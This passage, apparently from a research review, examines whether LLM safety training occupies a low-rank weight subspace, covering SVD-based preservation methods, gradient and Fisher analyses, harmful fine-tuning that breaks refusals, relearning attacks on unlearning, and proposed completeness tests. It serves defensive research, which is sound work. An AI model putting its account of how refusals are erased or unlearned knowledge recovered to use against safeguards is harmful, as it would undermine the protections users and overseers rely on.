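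LSSF also keeps many more directions than LoX. A threshold based on the entropy of the singular values determines the number. At a threshold of 0.9, the shares of directions kept in two matrices from the same layer differed by more than 30 percentage points, so LSSF kept over 30% in at least one matrix, compared with about 0.15% for LoX. In another test, refusals became nearly complete only when the threshold exceeded 0.8.

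The paper offers a proof that the activation subspace and the safety vector share the same directions. The proof splits the safety change into a part that affects safety and a part that suppresses general abilities, then excludes the second part from the main directions of WX because it does not affect safety. But SVD ranks directions by the size of their outputs, so a general change that produces large outputs on harmful requests would rank highly whether or not it affected refusals. The proof therefore assumes the step it needs to establish.

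*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GuardSpace, which uses a different weighting by applying SVD to WC, where C = XXᵀ. If harmful requests activate one input direction ten times as strongly as another, C weights the first 100 times as heavily, compared with ten times for X. GuardSpace freezes the top components and trains a LoRA adapter that starts from the weakest ones.

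It also limits which inputs the adapter can respond to. If no harmful request in the sample has any activation along some input direction, a weight change that responds only to that direction cannot alter the output on any of those requests. GuardSpace restricts the adapter to such directions with a projection P, which gives

BAPX = 0

For the sampled requests, this provides a form of completeness by design, because nothing the adapter learns can change the model's responses to them. The method needs enough unused input directions, and none remain if the sample contains 4,096 tokens with linearly independent activations in a 4,096-dimensional space. With fewer tokens, a new kind of harmful request could activate directions that the sample did not.

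After fine-tuning on school maths problems, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an average harmful score of 3.6% with GuardSpace and 14.4% with the best earlier method. Its maths accuracy was also slightly higher with GuardSpace.

### What gradients show about the finished change

A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would most quickly improve a model's performance on some examples. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared gradients from safety, maths and code examples in aligned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The singular values fell more steeply for the safety gradients than for the others, and they concluded that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace while gradients for useful tasks cover a broader one. Safety and task gradients often point in partly opposite directions, so their method, SPF, removes the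 part of each task update that conflicts with the safety subspace, which they estimate from as little as one example.

Many of the same researchers used this idea in *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) to repair models they had fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. They trained the models for ten passes on a single refusal chosen from 256 candidates. The table gives attack success rates.

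| Model | Original | After harmful training | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The group attributes the recovery to the low rank of the safety gradient, whose main directions are nearly opposite to the harmful ones. The single example also made all three models safer than they were before the harmful training.

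Low rank may also result from the form of the examples. Each token adds a rank-1 piece to the gradient, so a 30-token example gives a gradient of rank 30 at most, regardless of its content. Refusals also tend to be short and use similar words, while maths solutions and code vary more. A control with short, repetitive answers unrelated to safety would show how much of the steep decline comes from safety.

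Even if safety gradients are low-rank, the finished weight change can lie in different directions. Take a model with two weights, x and y, that both start at 0, and suppose the training loss is

½ × [100(x − 0.1)² + (y − 1)²]

At the start, the gradient has a size of 10 along x and 1 along y, so x accounts for 99% of its squared length. Training changes x by 0.1 and y by 1, so y accounts for 99% of the squared length of the total change. Because the loss is very sensitive to x, the gradient is large along x at the start, but x also soon reaches its best value and stops moving.

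Each of the two moves reduces the loss by 0.5. The largest direction of the finished change is y and the main direction of the first gradient is x, so a researcher who kept only one of them would lose half of the improvement.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* gives some evidence that gradients and activations match more closely than this example might suggest. It calculated how refusal gradients would change the activations, then compared those changes with the activations on refused prompts. At layer 15, the two subspaces overlapped more for refusal gradients than for gradients from random English or jailbreaks, on every dataset tested. However, the main axis of the predicted changes was only moderately aligned with the refusal direction, and the comparison does not involve the finished ΔW.

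### Curvature before and after alignment

Guo and colleagues measured sensitivity with the Fisher matrix. For each example, they calculated the gradient g of the log-probability of the correct answer, which is a refusal for safety examples. The Fisher matrix is the average of ggᵀ over the examples. Small weight changes along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue strongly affect the probability of the correct answer.

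One experiment used 100 safety examples and 100 science questions on the model before safety training. The largest eigenvalue made up 49.1% of the sum of the top 64 for safety and 27.1% for science. The five largest together made up 65.7% for safety and 51.6% for science. The gap between safety and science was widest in the late layers. In one of those layers, the largest eigenvalue made up 71.8% for safety and 22.3% for science.

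If these late layers are important for refusals, WeightWatch may miss relevant changes there because it leaves out the last three layers. Each eigenvector of the Fisher matrix assigns a value to every weight in a weight matrix, so it is itself a matrix of changes and can have any rank. Even when the Fisher matrix is concentrated, a few singular directions may not be enough, because one dominant Fisher direction could involve hundreds of them.

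As with gradients, part of the concentration could arise because the refusals are similar to one another, while the science answers differ by design. If all 100 refusals produced the same gradient, the Fisher matrix would have only one non-zero eigenvalue.

After safety training, the largest safety eigenvalues were about 100 times smaller in most layers. Guo and colleagues describe this as alignment making the safety geometry flatter. The drop may show only that the model had learned to refuse. In the simplest case, a choice between two answers, the gradient of the log-probability is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the squared gradient falls by a factor of 81. A Fisher matrix measured on the aligned model can therefore be small in the directions that safety training used most successfully.

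Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then increased the largest safety eigenvalue in the final layer's MLP output matrix by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 in the equivalent science experiment. Falling refusal probabilities would also increase the eigenvalues, but they cannot be the whole explanation because the eigenvalues in the middle layers continued to fall. The final layers seem to have changed in a way that the middle layers did not.

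Guo and colleagues also disagree with the explanation behind SPF. In their experiments, harmless training examples damaged safety to a similar extent whether they were chosen for strong gradient conflict with safety, for weak conflict, or at random. They conclude that gradient conflict can't be the main cause of the damage. Yet SPF protects models by removing the conflicting part of each update. Both results can hold if even the examples with the least conflict have some harmful component, and that component is enough to break refusals when it falls on a sensitive direction. Such a small component would be easy to overlook in an SVD of the weight change.

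### What sparse features add

SVD does not label the directions it finds, so Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to label changes in activations. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, an instruction-tuned model, to refuse harmful requests, solve maths problems, compare sentences and call software tools. An SVD of the change in activations gave the main directions for each copy. A language model then sorted the SAE features most closely aligned with those directions into groups such as reasoning, structure and safety.

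Chopra reports that the largest group of features for every task was "collateral", meaning unrelated to the training objective. For safety training, the published counts only partly support this. The table shows how many features were strongly aligned with the selected directions.

| Feature group | Layer 7 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral | 4 | 5 |
| Reasoning | 5 | 1 |
| Structure | 4 | 1 |
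| Persona | 3 | 1 |
| Multilingual | 3 | 0 |
| Code | 1 | 0 |
| Safety | 0 | 2 |

None of the features at layer 7 had a safety label, even though collateral features were not the largest group there. This fits Nakamura's finding that the largest change in activations is not necessarily the one most relevant to refusals.

However, Chopra subtracted the average change from the activations before applying SVD. If safety training adds roughly the same refusal signal to every prompt in the test set, this step removes it. The remaining directions describe how the change varies from token to token, so they could be mostly incidental even if the average change was closely related to safety.

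Chopra also concludes that safety training affects early layers more than late ones, because it switched 30 features on or off at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. The other three tasks switched at least as many at layer 22 as at layer 7. But the method lists the ten most affected features for each direction it flags as unusual. It flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, which gives exactly 30 and 10 features, so the evidence is a difference of two flagged directions in one small model.

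A more direct measure in the same study suggests the opposite. Chopra compared the complete set of SAE features before and after safety training and found a cosine similarity of 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22, so the later layer had changed more. The change was also less concentrated at layer 22, where any one flagged direction accounted for at most 20% of the variance, compared with 89% at layer 7. If the weight changes follow the same pattern, keeping the same number of directions in every layer would leave out the most in the layers whose features changed most.

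## Tests that could show a subspace to be complete

To show that a subspace is complete, researchers have to search outside it for anything that affects safety and find nothing. The strength of this evidence depends on which behaviours they tested and whether their tests could have detected an effect.

### Fixing the scope before choosing k

A completeness claim needs to list in writing the two models, the weight matrices and the safety behaviours it covers. For a chat model, the behaviours might include refusing plainly worded harmful requests, refusing the same requests in a jailbreak or another language, and responding well to a user who mentions self-harm. Without a written list, anyone who finds an effect outside the subspace can decide afterwards that the behaviour wasn't part of safety.

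Researchers would then choose k using some of these behaviours and test the residual on the others without changing k. The held-out behaviours should differ in kind from those used to choose k. Perin and colleagues chose k with plainly worded requests, so testing on more such requests would probably give the same result, but testing on jailbreaks might not.

### Comparing four models

With k fixed, researchers can build four models from the same weights and give them the same requests. The refusal rates in this example are invented.

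| Model | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Base | 10% |
| Base plus top-k part | 95% |
| Base plus residual | 40% |
| Aligned | 97% |

The top-k part looks sufficient, because it restores 85 of the 87 points that alignment added. But the residual alone adds 30 points, so the subspace is not complete. The interaction measures how far the two effects are from simply adding up:

interaction = aligned − (base plus top-k part) − (base plus residual) + base

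= 97 − 95 − 40 + 10 = −28

If the effects were additive, the aligned model would refuse 10 + 85 + 30 = 125% of requests, but its actual rate is 28 points lower. This negative interaction is a sign of redundancy. The residual adds 30 points on its own but only 2 when the top-k part is present, so it acts mainly as a backup.

Since no refusal rate can exceed 100%, some shortfall was inevitable. Odds have no such ceiling, so they can show whether the ceiling explains all of the redundancy. On its own, the residual raises the odds of refusal from 1:9 to 2:3, a factor of 6. With the top-k part present, it raises them from 19:1 to about 32:1, a factor of only 1.7, so the ceiling is not the full explanation. Harder requests would also help, by keeping all four rates away from 0 and 100%.

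A positive interaction means the parts have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. In the artificial tasks of Zhang, Jin and colleagues, the interaction for accuracy in the direct run on familiar tasks is 22.6 − 0.7 − 15.7 + 16.1 = 22.3 points.

If a subspace is complete, the base model should still behave like the base model after the residual is added, and like the aligned model after the top-k part is added. A subspace could pass both tests even if the residual contains two parts that cancel out, for example one that raises refusals by 20 points and another that lowers them by 20. If later training removed only the first part, the model would become less safe. Researchers should therefore also split the residual, by layer or at random, and test the pieces.

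The same approach could check other methods. *LSSF* describes the information in its discarded directions as redundant, citing a visualisation in which one matrix's values shrink towards zero as the method keeps fewer directions. Adding only the discarded part to the damaged model would test that claim directly.

### Controls and repeats

The residual can be large. In the LoX model aligned on the most data, it holds about 85% of the energy after the top ten directions are removed. Adding a change this large could alter a model's answers for reasons unrelated to safety. Altaf showed with maths problems that a random update of the same size can ruin a model. A judge may count a ruined model's answers as safe, so the four-model comparison needs both a control and a test of whether the answers make sense.

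One control keeps the residual's singular values but replaces its directions with random ones, so both have the same energy and rank. If this control ruins the model and the real residual does not, researchers learn little about safety from comparing them. To avoid that problem, they can train the same base model on ordinary instructions, with no harmful requests or refusals, and add the residual of that update instead. If refusals again rise by 30 points, safety training did not cause the increase.

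Even similar training runs are hard to match in both tokens and steps. Altaf gave his runs about the same number of tokens, but training on code took about 700 steps and training on instructions took about 1,850, because Python files are long. He therefore ran extra code training to match the number of steps, which took 2.5 to 2.7 times as many tokens.

The residual should keep its trained strength in these tests, because that is its strength in the aligned model. Rescaling it to the energy of the top-k part would instead test whether strong directions have more effect for their size. Ponkshe and colleagues used random controls to test this for later fine-tuning, but they did not test whether the residual of the alignment change affects safety.

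Researchers also need to repeat the whole procedure, including the training, with several random seeds. Altaf's confidence intervals describe variation between layers within one run, so he trained again with new seeds and data. The top directions will differ from run to run, but if the method is reliable, the residual should have no safety effect in any run. An effect in one run out of five would mean the method sometimes leaves out part of the safety training.

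### Planting behaviours of different strength and rarity

Planted behaviours can show what kind of safety behaviour a cut-off tends to miss. Researchers could add many arbitrary rules to an ordinary safety dataset, such as refusing to discuss a particular invented chemical. They could vary how often each rule appears, say from 1 in 100 training examples to 1 in 10,000, and how strongly the training rewards it. They could then add the top-k part to the base model and check which rules it follows.

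The test would produce a recall curve instead of a single detection rate. For example, recall might be 100% for common rules and 20% for rare ones, which would support the idea that rare behaviour lies in weak directions. The rules should be taught in the same training run as ordinary safety data, unlike in AuditBench, where each model had one hidden behaviour. Recall should be calculated only over the rules that the fully trained model follows.

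### How many requests are enough

Suppose a model fails on a share p of harmful requests. The chance that it passes n independent requests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean result rules out, at 95% confidence, any p for which this chance is below 5%. The remaining limit is

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 requests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. For a service that receives 10,000 harmful requests a day, that would mean 300 harmful answers a day. Lowering this upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a failure, and a single failure among them raises it to about 0.16%. The 100 requests that Perin and colleagues used were too few to exclude rare failures.

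The calculation applies to each behaviour separately, so 20 behaviours would need about 60,000 requests. It also assumes that the requests are independent. If 3,000 prompts are made by rewording each of 100 requests 30 times, they may provide little more information than the original 100. By the same formula, a top-k part that restores all 20 planted behaviours could still miss up to 14% of behaviours of that kind.

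The four-model comparison can detect redundancy with fewer requests than a truncation test. With 100 separate requests per model, the drop from 97% to 95% when the residual is removed from the aligned model has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it could easily be chance. The same sample is large enough to detect the 30 points that the residual adds to the base model, which have a margin of about 11, and the interaction of −28 points, which has a margin of about 12.5.

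### The standard in concept erasure

Research on concept erasure aims to remove information about a concept, such as gender, from a model's activations or from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. It can prove that a whole class of detectors will fail, which is a stronger result than a clean test.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative null-space projection in *Null It Out*. The method trains a linear classifier to predict a concept, removes the directions the classifier used, and repeats until no new linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common class. The concept is then called "linearly guarded". In an experiment on gender associations in word embeddings, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still reached 85.0%.

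*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated search with a theorem. It calls a concept linearly guarded when no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activation and always gives the same answer. It proves that this happens exactly when every class has the same average activation. Equal averages are sufficient for every convex loss, including the cross-entropy loss commonly used to train classifiers, because a linear predictor's average output for a class depends only on that class's average activation. The method then makes the smallest change to the activations, in mean squared distance, that equalises the averages.

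*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that, for a concept with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction after rescaling the activations. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection guarded gender about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method. The number of directions a method removes is therefore a poor measure of how many carry the concept, and k may likewise be a poor measure of the size of a model's safety training.

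The guarantee does not cover non-linear use. Suppose harmful requests produce a value of 2 or −2 along some direction, equally often, while harmless requests always produce 0. Both averages are 0, so the theorem's condition holds. But a layer that responds to the absolute value separates the two kinds of request perfectly. Even a cut-off at 1 on the signed value classifies 75% of a balanced set correctly, because the theorem limits average loss rather than accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives a similar warning about how well linear scores rank examples.

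It also applies only to the dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender could be guarded across all professions and still be predictable among nurses. Likewise, a method could remove the difference between harmful and harmless requests on average but leave it intact for requests about chemistry.

The standard doesn't carry over directly to weight space. A linear classifier trained on the residual's outputs would nearly always distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because the incoming activations already differ and a full-rank matrix preserves linear differences. The same would be true of a random matrix. A residual could also weaken safety without revealing which requests were harmful, if it pushed every answer equally towards compliance.

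A comparable guarantee for weights would need to show that a specified class of weight changes cannot affect a specified set of responses. GuardSpace's constraint does this for the adapter being trained and the sampled harmful requests, but not for the residual of a finished alignment change.

### Relearning what a model should have lost

Unlearning research deals with a similar problem, since a model that no longer gives an answer may still contain it. In a relearning test, researchers briefly retrain the model on part of what it should have forgotten and see how quickly it can answer again. Quick recovery suggests that unlearning only hid the information.

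Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. For example, unlearning removes the year the World Health Organization was founded only if the resulting weights would be the same, apart from randomness in training, whether the correct year was 1948 or 1949.

They argue that relearning time has no reliable baseline, because the model may be learning the facts afresh. So they divided independent facts into five groups of 157, unlearned all five, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pre-training, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining. In a control with randomly generated birthdays, a model that had never learned any of them reached at most 31.2% on the held-out group, compared with the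 25% expected from guessing among four options. Retraining on four groups had therefore taught the model little about the fifth.

A failure to recover the facts is weaker evidence than a recovery, because unlearning could have hidden each fact in a different part of the model, and retraining on some would then not bring back the rest. When the model had learned the birthdays by fine-tuning, recovery was below 35% with two of the three unlearning methods. Models also learn refusals late in training, as with those birthdays, so the results for pre-trained knowledge may not apply to refusals.

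Later studies show that the result depends heavily on how the model is retrained. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), three of five optimiser settings did not amount to a real attack. One of the three recovered nothing from any model, and another destroyed the models' general abilities. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), a treated model showed the unwanted behaviour at rates of only 2.2% and 3.3% after retraining on ten examples, but at 88.3% after 25. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that a model can also resist relearning because unlearning broke it. By contrast, *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained a model on two of five forgotten topics and recovered only 9 of 60 answers on the other three after 1,000 steps.

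A test based on quick recovery may also miss information in weak directions. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that unlearning mainly changes the directions in which activations vary most, and that relearning often reverses over 90% of those changes. With one common unlearning method, accuracy on questions about cyberattacks fell from 57.6% to 28.7%, then rose to 54.6% after retraining.

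Their simplified model of training predicts that the recovered share along a direction is about

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ is the spread of activations along the direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. A direction with a tenth of the spread needs 100 times as many steps. These are directions in activations, so they need not match the weak singular directions of ΔW. Aiming unlearning at the weak directions barely helped this method on its own, with accuracy after retraining at 53.9%. Together with another technique that filters gradients, it reduced that figure to 43.3%, compared with 50.5% for the other technique alone.

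To adapt the test to safety, researchers could train two models, the base model and the base model plus the residual, on the same ten refusals of weapons requests, then test both on fraud requests. The base model provides the baseline that relearning tests often lack. *UNO* (2025), which studies image models, uses a similar baseline, a model trained only on the data to be kept. If the model with the residual refuses 90% of the fraud requests and the base model refuses 55%, the residual probably retained something useful. If they refuse 90% and 88%, the ten examples probably taught both models to refuse. The residual might also speed up learning by making the model better at following instructions, so this test also needs the residual from ordinary instruction training as a control.

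A harder problem is that refusals are not independent, since learning to refuse weapons requests can teach a model to refuse fraud requests. Deeb and Roger say their test does not cover capabilities such as coding for this reason. Researchers could avoid this problem by planting arbitrary rules. They could train a model to refuse questions about 50 of 100 invented names, chosen at random, remove the top-k part, and retrain the model on 40 of the forbidden names and 40 of the allowed ones. Only information left in the residual could help the model tell the remaining ten forbidden names from the remaining ten allowed ones.

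### When an intervention creates its own effect

Changing a model along some directions can produce the expected behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use those directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with activation patching, which copies part of the activation from one prompt into the model's run on another.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for prompt A and −1 for prompt B, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for both prompts, though setting it to 1 would change the answer. Neither number explains why the model answers A and B differently. But if a researcher replaces B's component along the diagonal between the two numbers with A's, B's activation moves from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the answer changes. The intervention uses the prompts' difference in the first number to change the second,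 which activates a pathway that was inactive for both prompts.

The group found this pattern in a model choosing which of two names completes a sentence. Patching one direction inside an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. The reduction fell to 13.5% when they removed the component of that direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference. The effect also appeared with 100-dimensional subspaces, so using more directions does not prevent it. A direction in the residual stream, however, kept most of its effect in the same checks.

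The warning also applies to weight edits. Makelov and colleagues showed that a rank-1 edit, such as one that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, can work through the same kind of inactive pathway. Such an edit can succeed even in a layer that does not store the fact.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the observed cases to how Makelov et al. trained and evaluated their interventions. The dispute is mainly about what to call an illusion, and the arithmetic of the example holds either way.

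Adding the top-k part of a weight difference can make the base model refuse through a mechanism that the aligned model hardly uses. The risk is probably lower than in the patching experiments, because SVD selects directions by size without searching for an effect, but it grows when researchers amplify the directions. They can check for this problem by measuring whether harmful and harmless requests produce different activations along the chosen input directions in the unedited aligned model, and whether later layers respond to the resulting outputs.

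### Which tests researchers have run

Published work on weight differences covers only parts of this programme.

| Test | Work on weight differences |
|---|---|
| Base plus top-k part | Perin and colleagues, with 100 plainly worded requests |
| Base plus residual | Zhang, Jin and colleagues on artificial tasks, and one study of robot controllers; apparently none on refusals |
| k chosen on some safety behaviours and tested on others | Apparently none |
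| Random controls | Ponkshe and colleagues, for later fine-tuning; Sun and Troitskii, for text classifiers |
| Repeated training runs | Altaf, for the overlap of directions, without safety data |
| Planted behaviours | Zhong and Raghunathan; Naphade and colleagues; neither varied rarity systematically |
| Proof that a class of detectors fails | Apparently none for the residual |
| Relearning from the residual | Apparently none |

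The most useful missing test is to measure refusals in the base model plus the residual. Perin and colleagues already had that model's weights, so the test would have required no further training.

A subspace that passed every test would be shown complete only within the stated scope, and the evidence would be support rather than proof, because the tests could not cover every combination of changes. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 168 attention and MLP matrices, so removing the residuals from every pair would require 14,028 edited models, and removing them from every group of three would require 776,216. The four-model comparison also leaves out the base model's contribution to safety, because all four models contain it.
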